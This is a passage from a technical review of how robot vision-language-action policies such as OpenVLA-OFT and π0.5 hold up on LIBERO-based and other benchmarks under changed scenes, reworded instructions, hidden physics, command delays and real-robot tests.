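Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found a much stronger effect. They point out that the standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and furniture, and changes the starting positions so little that a person would hardly notice. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating learned motions.

LIBERO-PRO makes five kinds of change. It alters an object's colour, texture or size, moves objects to new areas, rewords the instruction, swaps the setting for another of LIBERO's five, or replaces the task with a new one. The new tasks use only actions and objects from the training data. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on all 40 tasks, with 50 attempts per task under each change. Other developers have since used LIBERO-PRO, sometimes with fewer attempts. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), for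 example, uses 20 per task.

π0.5 did best of the three models. The table gives its success in %, leaving out the new tasks.

| Suite | Clean | New look | Reworded | New setting | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98 | 97 | 97 | 46 | 20 |
| Object | 98 | 98 | 96 | 73 | 17 |
| Goal | 97 | 97 | 97 | 46 | 38 |
| Long | 93 | 92 | 93 | 46 | 8 |

With the objects moved, OpenVLA failed every attempt, and π0's only successes were in 10% of runs on two of the 40 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also varied the distance and found that OpenVLA and π0 fail beyond a displacement of 0.2 units, presumably metres, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Those are large distances on a tabletop, and probably much larger than most displacements in LIBERO-Plus.

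The model that Zhou and colleagues call OpenVLA is probably OpenVLA-OFT, because it averages 97% on the clean tasks. OpenVLA-OFT scores similarly in LIBERO-Plus, where the original OpenVLA reaches only 76.5%.

π0.5's averages conceal an all-or-nothing pattern, which is visible in the scores by task on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage*. With the objects moved, π0.5 succeeds in at least 88% of runs on seven tasks and in at most 2% on 28, with only five tasks in between. In the Goal suite, it opens the drawer and puts the bowl inside in 94% of runs, but it never gets the bowl onto the plate, the stove or the cabinet. A policy with a general but imprecise ability to find objects would have middling scores on most tasks. π0.5 seems to cope with some new arrangements and not at all with others.

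All three models failed every trial on 23 of the 40 rearranged tasks. Zhou and colleagues state that the new positions respect physical constraints and the task definitions, but a scripted controller that solved all 40 tasks would be stronger evidence that the failures come from the policies rather than from impossible tasks.

Replacing the task had an even larger effect. OpenVLA and π0 never completed a new task, and π0.5's success rate never exceeded 4% on any of them. Zhou and colleagues also show individual runs in which the arm's path barely changed when they replaced the target with an unrelated object, moved it, removed it, or made the instruction nonsensical. In one run, the arm picked up alphabet soup that had been put in the salad dressing's place. That run alone is weak evidence, because no demonstration shows a robot declining a task. It is harder to explain why the arm would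 reach for an object that is no longer there unless a remembered position drives the motion.

### Why a small loss can mean that the words do not matter

Zhou and colleagues write that the models cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions, but their own scores do not support this. For all three models, rewording lowers the average for a suite by two points at most. (They print an average of 90% for π0 on the reworded Object suite, but its ten task scores average 97%.)

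LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions more heavily. A language model adds irrelevant context, changes how much reasoning the instruction requires, or replaces familiar nouns with descriptions, such as "flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in 81.5% of runs, down from 97.1% with the original wording.

A policy that ignored the instruction would also pass this test, because rewording the instruction doesn't change the camera images. Passing therefore doesn't establish that a policy understands language. Other changes to the instruction can distinguish policies that understand it from policies that ignore it.

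| Instruction | If the policy understands it | If it matches familiar words | If it ignores the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Small loss | Large loss | No loss |
| Blank | Fails, or guesses from the scene | Fails, or guesses from the scene | No loss |
| Names another object in the scene | Performs the new task | Performs the new task | Performs the old task |

Fei and colleagues ran both of the other tests. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept almost all its success on the Object suite but lost a good deal on the long suite. They attribute this loss to longer tasks needing more guidance. The policy also never saw a blank instruction in training, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

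The other test changed both the instruction and the goal on the Object suite. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, most steeply for OpenVLA-OFT. The success rate alone doesn't show why, since a policy might understand the new instruction but be unable to grasp an object that was never the target in that place. The recorded runs are better evidence, because the arm often went for the original object.

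Together, the two tests are strong evidence that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the words on the Object suite. Fei and colleagues' broader claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely does not fit their results for other models. Rewording the instructions would not lower the score of a model that ignored them completely, but it lowers the original OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points, π0's by 33.2, and the average over all ten checkpoints by 25.3.

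### Scenes that give the task away

For many LIBERO tasks, ignoring the instruction is a perfectly good strategy. Let o be what the robot observes, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. If every scene comes with only one instruction, o already determines ℓ, and

p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o).

The instruction then adds nothing that would help predict the action, and training gives the network no reason to read it.

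Chen and colleagues' task list shows that the scene alone usually identifies the task in the long suite. Eight of the ten tasks have a scene to themselves, and the other two share a scene but put different pairs of groceries in the basket. A policy that recognised the scenes and guessed between those two tasks could succeed about 90% of the time without any instruction. If removing the instruction causes a large loss on this suite, the missing information can therefore explain only a small part of it.

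The Goal suite is different because its ten tasks share one scene. The first image fits all ten tasks, so a policy without an instruction should complete the right one in only about one attempt in ten. Once the arm is moving toward the wine bottle, the image narrows the choice, so the instruction probably matters most at the start. LIBERO-Plus reports a significant loss under a blank instruction only for the long suite, which is puzzling because the Goal suite should show the largest loss.

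*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran a wrong-instruction probe on all four suites, giving the policy the instruction for another task while leaving the scene unchanged. If the policy still completes the original task, its success doesn't depend on the instruction. Suppose a policy completes the original task in 97% of runs with the right instruction and 92% with a wrong one. Then only five percentage points of its success depend on the instruction, and a paraphrase should lower success by no more than that, unless it does more harm than a wrong instruction.

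On the Goal suite, all of OpenVLA-OFT's and π0.5's success depended on the instruction. It was also the only suite where paraphrasing the instruction lowered their scores, by 10.4 points for OpenVLA-OFT. These results are consistent with what Fei and colleagues found on the Object suite but contradict their general conclusion, since the same policy uses the instruction when it has to choose between tasks. Because a policy can't succeed on Goal by ignoring the instruction, *LIBERO-PRO*'s rewording scores are more meaningful there, and the models do seem to tolerate mild rewording.

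Unlike OpenVLA-OFT, the original OpenVLA needed the instruction for nearly all its success on every suite, including those where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. The two models have the same backbone and LIBERO data, so training on data that makes it possible to ignore the instruction does not always produce a model that ignores it. Any of the differences in inputs and action generation between the two models could be the cause.

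A policy can rely on the instruction without understanding it. On the Spatial suite, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of runs with the exact training sentence and in 47.6% with a paraphrase. Each released LIBERO checkpoint of this model learned from ten sentences, one per task, and the standard test repeats them word for word. The probe doesn't establish understanding either, because a policy may fail under a wrong instruction without attempting the task that the instruction names.

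One author judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases changed the task, although a language model had approved them. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the pairs judged equivalent, every performance loss stayed within its original 95% interval.

### Extra clauses in the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT does not simply ignore language, because adding words to the instruction harms it. When LIBERO-MOR's distractor instruction adds a single clause, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only one of 200 runs. Its relative robustness over the three strengths is 0.4%. AVA-VLA does almost as badly, with three successes in 200, while the other five models keep roughly 60 to 73% of their clean success rate.

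The table shows success in % for five models at the strongest setting of each language change.

| Policy | Paraphrase | Ambiguous | Typos | Extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.5 | 61.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 61.0 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 61.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 64.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 60.5 |
| UniVLA | 54.0 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 47.5 |

Because of LIBERO-MOR's unexplained loss, comparisons within a row are more reliable than the absolute values. π0.5 scores about as well with three extra clauses as it does under most mild changes, and the clauses may not have lowered its score at all.

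The ambiguous instruction lacks most of the words that single out an object. GR00T and TBD-VLA do far worse with it than with a paraphrase, as one would expect of policies that use those words. OpenVLA-OFT does no worse, so it apparently finds the object by other means. GR00T's result warrants some caution because its score already falls to 44.0% when each such word has only a 25% chance of deletion, and raising that chance to 92% lowers its score by only 3.5 more points.

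OpenVLA-OFT thus handles missing and misspelt words, but its performance collapses when a clause is added to the instruction. It might be trying to carry out the added clause, or the unfamiliar format might disrupt it. Length is probably not the problem, because some rewrites in LIBERO-Plus also add irrelevant context, and OpenVLA-OFT's overall score of 81.5% would likely be lower if it collapsed on those. Chen and colleagues suggest examining the instruction format, attention and the coverage of the training data. Recordings of the failed runs would show whether the arm reaches for an object named in the added clause.

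### Newer models and harder paraphrases

Newer models score somewhat higher on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* reports 83.86% for ABot-M0, compared with 79.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 58.8% for π0 on the same filtered set, but cautions that this does not show that the model understands all language variations. A model can also infer many of these tasks from the scene, so part of the score may come from recognizing the scene.

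LIBERO-Para, a 2026 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, avoids most of this problem by using the Goal suite, where a policy has to read the instruction. Of LIBERO-Para's 4,092 reworded instructions, 870 change only the wording of the action, 259 change only the name of the object, and 2,963 change both, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Nearly four in five therefore rename an object.

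These paraphrases reduced success by 22 to 52 points across seven VLAs, according to Li and colleagues' summary of the results. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the changed object names and conclude that the models match familiar words instead of connecting their meaning to the scene. The results for OpenVLA-OFT fit this explanation. It lost about 33 points on LIBERO-Para but only 10.4 when Li and colleagues paraphrased the same tasks and kept every reference to an object. The two tests may also differ in other ways.

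Wang and colleagues tested six current models on LIBERO-Para without training any of them on paraphrases. Success ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%, even though the models score almost the same on the clean tasks. UnifoLM-VLA-0 scored highest, but its evaluation is not one of the three that Wang and colleagues consider fully faithful. Because these tasks require the instruction, a score of 82% is much better evidence of language use than a similar score on LIBERO-Plus. It suggests that at least one current model handles unfamiliar wording fairly well.

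A model that handles visual changes well may not handle new wording well. π0.5 has the best average of the six models on LIBERO-Plus but only the fourth-best score on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy drops from second to fifth.

Broad training before LIBERO does not ensure that a policy follows instructions either. π0.5 learned from many robots and scenes, but Hou and Zhao's *LangGap* (2026) reports, in Li and colleagues' summary, that it largely ignores the instruction when each layout has only one task. The data used for the final adaptation seem to matter a lot. If a company adapts a model to a workstation with demonstrations of a single task, the robot may do that task well but be unable to switch when asked for another. Demonstrating several tasks from the same starting scene would at least make the instruction useful during training, and testing the finished policy with wrong instructions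 would show whether it uses them.

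## What happens when the physics changes and the camera cannot show it?

Most policies keep sending the commands they learned, even when the object or the arm no longer responds as it did in training. The harm depends more on the kind of change than on its apparent size. In simulation, policies cope well with lost commands and with objects twice their usual weight. But a constant error of 3% of the largest possible command, or a delay of a quarter of a second, can make an otherwise reliable policy fail most of the time.

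### Where a hidden change acts

A hidden physical change alters load, friction, actuator strength or delay without altering the camera image. It can act in four places.

| Where | Examples | Effect of an unchanged command |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Mass, centre of mass, friction | The object slips or tilts in the gripper |
| Robot | Weak joint, payload, low controller gain | The hand stops short or sags |
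| Timing | Late or dropped commands | The hand makes a move meant for an earlier moment, or misses one |
| Outside force | A push or a steady pull | The hand ends up where no demonstration went |

Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object of mass m only if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the mass doubles or the friction halves, the fingers have to press twice as hard. A LIBERO policy can only open or close the gripper, so it cannot choose a firmer grip. An off-centre mass also exerts a torque on the fingers. If they hold a 1 kg object 1.5 cm from its centre of mass, the torque is about 0.15 newton metres, and the object may tilt before the robot places it.

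The policy commands a hand movement, which a controller converts into joint torques. The gain is the ratio of actual to commanded movement. If it falls to 0.5, a 4 cm command moves the hand only 2 cm. A payload pulls the hand down, and a weak joint falls short of the commanded movement mainly in positions where it carries the most weight.

The cameras show that the hand has ended up in the wrong place, so a policy can correct part of the error from the next images. But most of these policies receive only the current images and readings, with no record of their earlier commands. They cannot compare the commanded motion with the actual motion, so they keep sending commands of the usual size.

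In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to correct such commands during a run. They also tested five frozen policies without this correction under eleven changes to the simulated robot, such as commands scaled to 30% or 50%, a 35-newton load on the hand while it holds an object, joints limited to 70% or 80% of their torque, and a delay of six steps. The five policies succeeded in 27.8% of runs on average, and the best, π0.5, in 35.0%.

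Part of this loss occurs because the robot moves too slowly to finish in time. If the arm covers only 30% of each commanded distance, a motion of 120 steps takes 400, which is over the usual limit in three of LIBERO's four suites. In two runs that *RoboAda* shows, one with a load and one with a weak joint, the world action model Cosmos Policy chose the right route but ran out of time after 280 and 520 steps. With corrected commands, the same attempts took 167 and 217 steps.

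Wear inside the arm can hurt performance as much as a load. Cosmos Policy's success rate fell from 97.5% to 28.3% when the friction in every joint doubled. It fell to 40.8% when the controller misjudged the torque needed to hold up the arm's own weight by 20 to 40%, and to 69.2% when this error occurred only during grasping.

### Small errors that persist

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO under 17 perturbations before proposing a training method. π0 had the highest average, 27.9 points above OpenVLA's and 5.1 above π0-FAST's. Its success rate without perturbations was 96.0%.

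| What changes | Perturbations | π0's mean success (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 5 | 44.5 | Constant bias, 23.0 |
| Observation | 6 | 62.6 | Dead pixels, 20.8 |
| Environment | 3 | 74.8 | External force, 37.1 |
| Instruction | 3 | 80.9 | Changed words, 78.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that action is the most fragile of the four. The next table lists the five action perturbations, with the settings *RoboAda* took from the released code. The largest possible command is 1.

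| Change to the commands | Setting | π0's success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | An offset of up to 0.04 either way, fixed for the whole attempt | 63.5 |
| Bias | 0.03 added to every command | 23.0 |
| Gaussian noise | Random error with standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4 |
| Flips | Each number has a 5% chance of becoming 1 or −1 | 52.7 |
| Spikes | Each number has a 5% chance of gaining 1 or −1 | 51.7 |

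The bias is ten times smaller than the typical Gaussian error, yet it does slightly more harm. A constant error b adds up to nb over n commands, while independent random errors of size σ partly cancel and add up to about σ√n. With b = 0.03 and σ = 0.3, the two totals are equal after 100 commands, or five seconds. Since a command of 1 corresponds to a 5 cm movement, either error would by then put the hand about 15 cm off if nothing corrected it.

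The same reasoning helps explain why two studies got very different results with the same amount of action noise. Guo and colleagues report that π0 succeeds in 52.4% of runs with noise of 0.05 and in none with noise of 0.1, which is 5% of the range from −1 to 1. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues also added noise of 0.1 to the commands, and π0.5 still succeeded in 68.5% of runs, only 4.5 points less than with noise of 0.01. The two models differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The settings above indicate that Guo and colleagues' noise probably stays the same throughout an attempt, which would make the arm drift steadily in one direction.

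Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to small imitation errors that compound. That is plausible, but the ranking of the four groups also depends on which perturbations a tester picks and how strong they are. Guo and colleagues express every strength as a percentage of the maximum value. An error of 5% of the largest command can be large compared with the commands used in a careful final approach, while 5% noise in an image leaves it easy to read.

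In LIBERO-MOR, by contrast, action perturbations hurt least. Policies keep 60.8% of their clean success rate on average when actions are perturbed, compared with 56.4% for language, 55.4% for vision and 54.0% for proprioception. None of the three action perturbations is a constant offset. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that policies are fragile to errors that keep pushing the arm in the same direction.

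The absolute figures for π0 seem reliable, because *RoboAda* repeated the five action tests and got an average of 45.0%. Newer policies score higher but are still far from robust, with π0.5 averaging 62.8%, Cosmos Policy 64.4% and OpenVLA-OFT only 46.6%. Guo and colleagues also tried BYOVLA, which edits distracting regions out of the image, and found no gain outside the visual tests.

An outside push, unlike a bias, is temporary. In *RoboAda*, a force of 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kg, pushes the gripper sideways for roughly a quarter of a second. Success ranges from 17.0% for OpenVLA-OFT to 45.0% for Cosmos Policy. After the push, the arm works normally again and the cameras show where it is, so the policy has to continue from an unusual position. π0.5 succeeds in 38.5% of runs with a push, compared with about 75% when the arm starts in an altered position. One likely reason is that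 a mid-task push can also knock over or dislodge the object.

### Why late commands do more harm than lost ones

On average, the seven policies keep 47.72% of their clean success under LIBERO-MOR's delays and 70.16% when commands go missing. The table gives success in % for four of the policies. One step lasts 0.05 seconds.

| Policy | 1 step late | 3 steps | 5 steps | 5% dropped | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
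| π0.5 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 65.0 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.0 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| UniVLA | 51.0 | 34.0 | 15.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 49.5 |

The trend within a row matters more than the level because LIBERO-MOR has an unexplained loss. Longer delays hurt every policy. Dropping one command in five does hardly more harm than dropping one in twenty, and dropped commands may have almost no effect of their own.

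Suppose the hand is 10 cm from a bowl and the policy outputs ten commands of 1 cm each before it receives new images. If two of the commands are lost, the hand stops 2 cm short. The gap is visible in the next images, so the policy closes it with its next chunk of commands.

If every command arrives five steps late, only five have taken effect when the policy receives its next image. The image shows the hand still 5 cm from the bowl, so the new chunk adds another 5 cm of movement. But five old commands have yet to take effect, and the hand ends up 5 cm past the bowl. With a delay of one step, it would overshoot by only 1 cm, which a grasp can often tolerate.

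The harm thus comes from combining late commands with fresh images. If the scene stood still, a robot that replayed a fixed motion without using camera images would trace the same path a quarter of a second later and perform just as well. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results, in which performance fell steeply under delay and stayed flat when commands were dropped.

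### Delay when the object moves

Even a robot with a perfect connection acts on slightly old information, because its neural network takes time to compute. Standard simulators pause during that time. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulation running and places the target objects of all 40 LIBERO tasks on invisible moving platforms. A single camera image shows where an object is, but not how fast it is moving.

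Six policies that had never trained on moving objects scored between 94.2% and 98.5% when the platforms were still, and between 27.3% (OpenVLA-OFT) and 57.8% (π0.5) when the platforms moved. As the speed rose from 3 to 9 cm per second, π0.5's score fell from 64.8% to 51.2%. These scores are slightly inflated because Ren and colleagues chose the best chunk length for each policy using the same episodes they report.

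Computing time alone explains only a small error. π0.5 needs 60 milliseconds, which the simulator rounds up to two steps, or 0.1 seconds. An object moving at 9 cm per second travels 0.9 cm in that time. If the robot then executes ten commands before it uses a new image, the object moves another 4.5 cm.

A policy can look more often by using fewer commands from each chunk, but only if the network computes the next chunk in time. Ren and colleagues also ran a slower version of π0.5, which needs 147 milliseconds per chunk, and let it compute the next chunk while the arm was still moving. When it used only one command per chunk, the arm ran out of commands most of the time and no attempt succeeded. With four commands per chunk, success was 23.9%. It peaked at 48.4% with six, the shortest tested length at which the arm never had to wait, and fell to 39.3% with sixteen. A policy's robustness to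 timing therefore depends partly on computing speed and scheduling, which the network's weights do not determine.

### False readings of the hand's position

A faulty sensor can also disrupt a policy without changing the image. LIBERO-MOR adds random errors to the reading of the hand's position and orientation, and only occlusion does more harm among its perturbations. Under these errors, mean relative robustness is 39.10%, ranging from 29.30% to 50.69%. A separate test removes the readings, either intermittently or completely. The table gives success rates in %.

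| Policy | Error of 1 cm, 5° | 3 cm, 10° | 5 cm, 15° | 10% missing | 50% | All missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 31.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 59.5 | 33.5 | 16.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| UniVLA | 47.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.0 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 61.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 65.0 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 68.0 | 39.5 | 0.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TBD-VLA almost never succeed without the readings. The success rates of π0.5, GR00T and UniVLA fall no further when every reading is missing, so these models can work from the images alone. Oddly, wrong readings still cause a large drop.

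The policies may rely on proprioceptive readings when these look valid and fall back on the images when they receive only zeros. Another possible explanation is that the errors affect more than the policy. Chen and colleagues describe both tests as changes to the policy's inputs, but their list of settings assigns the errors to the robot's "state" and the missing readings to its "sensor". If the arm's controller also used the wrong position, the arm would move wrongly whatever the policy did. Running the test on a policy that takes no proprioception would distinguish between the two explanations.

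### Objects that weigh more than they look

LIBERO-MOR's object-dynamics test multiplies mass and friction by a random factor, between 0.8 and 1.25 at the mildest setting and between 0.5 and 2 at the strongest. As the range widens, π0.5 scores 66.5%, 70.5% and 71.0%, and GR00T N1.7 scores 67.5%, 66.5% and 66.5%. Larger changes do no further harm, so the test gives no sign that mass and friction matter, even though the mean relative robustness of 69.72% might suggest a moderate loss.

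This is because the objects are so light. According to *RoboAda*, LIBERO's movable objects weigh between 5 and 136 grams, with a median of 23 grams. Doubling their mass makes no practical difference to an arm that can lift kilograms. In a pilot test, even 20 times the mass and a tenth of the friction left success unchanged.

At 100 times its original mass, the median object weighs 2.3 kg and still looks the same. Cosmos Policy's success rate falls from 98.8% to 58.0% at that mass, and to 36.8% at 200 times. Five policies average 59.0% at 100 times the mass. They do worst on the long suite, at 24.4%, and reach 49.2% on the Object suite, where every task lifts an item into a basket. On the other two suites, most attempts still succeed. In this simulator, these policies would probably handle a grocery item of normal weight, but they would have trouble with a tin filled with lead.

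In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and varied 13 attributes at once. Each model attempted each task 100 times. The middle column shows the success rate (%) when only the scene's layout and appearance vary.

| Model | Clean | Layout and appearance | With the 13 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
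| Fast-WAM | 91.9 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Motus | 88.7 | 87.0 | 39.6 |
| FACT | 88.4 | 86.6 | 39.1 |
| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7 | 92.8 | 37.8 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 31.6 |

Changes in layout and appearance lower scores by at most 6 points, while changes in the 13 attributes lower them by a further 45 to 55. The paper treats this larger drop as a physical robustness gap, but the attributes include object size, table height and tilt, and camera position, all of which can change the image. The table can be up to 8 cm lower than in training, and the camera can turn by up to 10 degrees. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera alone greatly reduces performance.

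*RoboTwin-Phys* can vary the physics separately, but the paper reports no such run, so how much of the loss comes from physics is unknown. In three tasks, the robot only presses a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler, so the object's weight and balance should matter little. The five models still average only 49% on these tasks, compared with 38% over all tasks. This suggests that, unless the three tasks were unusually hard to begin with, much of the loss comes from something other than heavy or unbalanced objects, such as the lower table, the moved camera or stiffer arm joints.

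The clean and layout scores also come from other published evaluations, and the team measured only the scores in the last column. Small differences in set-up could widen the gap, but they are very unlikely to add 45 points.

The results of the different tests are easier to reconcile side by side.

| Test | Mass | Friction | Other changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MOR | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.5 to 2 times | None | No visible effect of size |
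| *RoboAda*, pilot | 20 times | 0.1 times | None | No change |
| *RoboAda* | 100 times | Unchanged | None | Cosmos Policy falls from 98.8% to 58.0% |
| *RoboTwin-Phys* | 0.125 to 4 times | Coefficient of 0.01 to 1.25 | 11 more attributes | π0.5 falls from 76.8% to 31.6% |

The mass factors in *RoboTwin-Phys* are modest, so mass is unlikely to be the main cause unless the objects start out much heavier than LIBERO's. The friction range is extreme at the low end, where a coefficient of 0.01 means each finger has to press with 50 times the object's weight to hold it. A planner first checks that every test case has a solution, but it plans for the actual scene, while the policy has to rely on its observations. All the changes also occur together, and in LIBERO-Plus, combined changes did more harm than the effects of single changes predicted.

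### Throwing an object of unknown weight

Throwing depends more on hidden properties than placing does, because the robot cannot correct anything after the release. In *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm throws objects into containers beyond its reach. Its nine tasks combine three types of object (evenly weighted, heavier at one end, or with mass that shifts during the motion) with three types of target (a single container, one of several, or a moving one). Each object's mass varies by a factor of 0.5 to 2, its friction by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, and its centre of mass by up to 15 mm along each axis, all independently of its appearance.

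A scripted planner produced the demonstrations, and it had information that the policies lack. It received the object's mass, centre of mass and inertia. It then searched for a release position p, a release velocity v and a flight time τ that satisfy

p + vτ + ½gτ² = position of the target on arrival.

If a throw missed, the planner shifted its aim by half the error and tried again. Vo and colleagues kept only the successful throws.

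Mass does not appear in the equation because, without air resistance, heavy and light objects released in the same way follow the same path. Before the release, however, a heavy object slows the arm, an object with an off-centre centre of mass twists in the grip, and friction affects how the object slides as the fingers open. The planner compensated for these effects in its demonstrations, so the same picture can go with different arm motions. A policy that sees only the picture can learn an average of these motions or pick one of them, and neither will suit every mass.

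Vo and colleagues trained each model separately for each task and ran it 50 times per task. The average success rate was 0.9% for GR00T N1.7, 0.2% for DynamicVLA, a small model built for fast reactions, and 2.4% for ForceVLA, which also receives force readings from the wrist. Together, the three models succeeded in 16 of 1,350 runs.

Most of these failures happened before any throw. The gripper secured the object in only 21.24% of runs, about 287 in all, and 5.6% of those ended in a successful throw. Missed throws make up only 10.6% of all failures, or about 141 runs, so in many of the other runs where the gripper secured the object, the robot probably dropped it before throwing. If both counts cover the same runs, about one in ten actual throws hit the target. That is still poor, but the headline averages reflect reaching and grasping in unfamiliar scenes more than physics.

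Vo and colleagues then gave the policies each object's true physical properties as an extra input, testing only evenly weighted objects and one fixed target. Success rose by 12.5 points for GR00T and 24 points for ForceVLA but did not change for DynamicVLA. This is the best evidence in the paper that missing physical information limits the throws.

The size of the gain is less certain. The paper says the information roughly doubles success, but adding these gains to the main results' scores of 6% and 10% would more than triple them. A gain of 12.5 points is also impossible between two sets of 50 runs, whose success rates can differ only in steps of 2 points, so the comparison must have used other conditions or a different number of runs.

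The task remains hard even when the physics is fixed. In a further test with a single fixed target, Vo and colleagues removed all random variation, including in the camera, the lighting, and the object's position and physical properties. ForceVLA's average rose from 3.3% to 35.3%, and GR00T's from 2% to 9.3%. ForceVLA's best result, with evenly weighted objects, was 44%. Because everything was fixed at once, the test does not show how much of the gain came from fixing the physics.

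The team also built three real cubes that look identical. One has evenly distributed mass, one has a metal insert near a corner, and one is hollow and light. For the hollow cube, they put slippery tape on the gripper's fingers. The table gives the percentage of successful throws out of 50 for each cube.

| Policy | Even mass | Metal insert | Light and slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
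| DynamicVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ForceVLA | 58 | 56 | 40 |

The metal insert made almost no difference to ForceVLA. With the slippery cube, it had nine fewer successes out of 50, which could still be due to chance. Vo and colleagues attribute ForceVLA's large lead over GR00T to its force sensor, which registers an object's weight as soon as the arm lifts it. That is reasonable, but the two models differ in much more than the sensor. Retraining ForceVLA without the force readings would show how much of the lead comes from them.

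## Do the simulated failures appear on real robots, and what do failed runs look like?

Real robots also fail when the lighting, background or objects change, but the changes that cause the most trouble can differ from those in simulation. In one study, π0.5 almost always failed under new lighting and a new background, although it copes with both in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus. Failed runs often go wrong at the grasp, where the gripper may miss by less than a centimetre, and the robot seldom recovers. Many of these studies are too small to distinguish between policies that perform similarly.

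### Colosseum V2 and its hardware check

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated test with a wider range of tasks than LIBERO. Sixteen tasks use one Franka arm and twelve use two arms. They include plugging in a charger, hammering a nail and handing over a bottle. Nineteen perturbations change the scene's appearance, the instruction, the size of objects or the starting poses. Each policy runs 200 episodes for every combination of task and perturbation.

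The team compared π0.5 with ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a much smaller imitation-learning policy that was not pre-trained on robot or web data. Both learned from 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task.

| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success (%) | 29.2 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 12.6 |
| Mean loss from visual changes | 28.6 | 29.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
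| Loss from a paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Loss from random starting poses | 21.8 | 40.9 | 12.9 | 51.4 |

The losses seem to be in percentage points, averaged over tasks with a clean success rate of at least 10%, but the paper is not consistent about the unit.

ACT's success rate barely drops under any change to the instruction, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that the model ignores the words. They attribute π0.5's smaller drops under visual changes to its pre-training and larger vision encoder. π0.5 also has less room to drop because its clean success rate is lower, but on the one-arm tasks the clean rates are too close to explain a nearly fourfold difference in the drops.

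Undertraining may explain part of π0.5's low clean success. Going by the batch sizes and step counts, ACT processed about 33 million training samples for the one-arm tasks, while π0.5 processed only 2 million.

For the hardware check, the team trained a new ACT policy on 60 real demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as lifting a cube and taking a dish from a rack. They ran each task 20 times under each of seven conditions: no change, no instruction, a different object size, and new colours for the object, table, background or light. This gave 700 trials across 35 task-condition pairs.

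Across the 35 pairs, R² was 0.49, so a straight-line fit accounts for about half the variation in success. The abstract calls the correlations strong, which somewhat overstates them. R² also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks, as well as the effects of perturbations. If raising a cube is easy and rotating an arrow is hard both in simulation and on the real robot, the correlation rises even if the simulator doesn't predict the effects of perturbations at all.

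Relative robustness, a more direct comparison, differed between simulation and hardware by 12.3 points on average. With 20 trials per condition, sampling error alone could explain much of that gap.

The check left out the changes that matter most, camera position and random starting poses, and it didn't test a VLA. It supports using the simulator as a rough guide to how colour, light and object size affect ACT, but it doesn't show whether π0.5's simulated weaknesses also appear on a real arm.

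Simulated scores can also be too low. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) found that policies from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) turned a mug upright more often on the real robot than in simulation. When the team cut the real recordings off at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate was similarly low.

### Deliberate changes on real robots

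*RADAR* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs on a real Franka arm that moves blocks. Software reconstructs the final scene in 3D from camera images and scores how much the block's final position overlaps with its target. Without perturbations, π0 and π0-FAST each succeeded in two of 32 trials, while OpenVLA and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA, never succeeded. Only π0.5 succeeded often enough to show an effect from perturbations.

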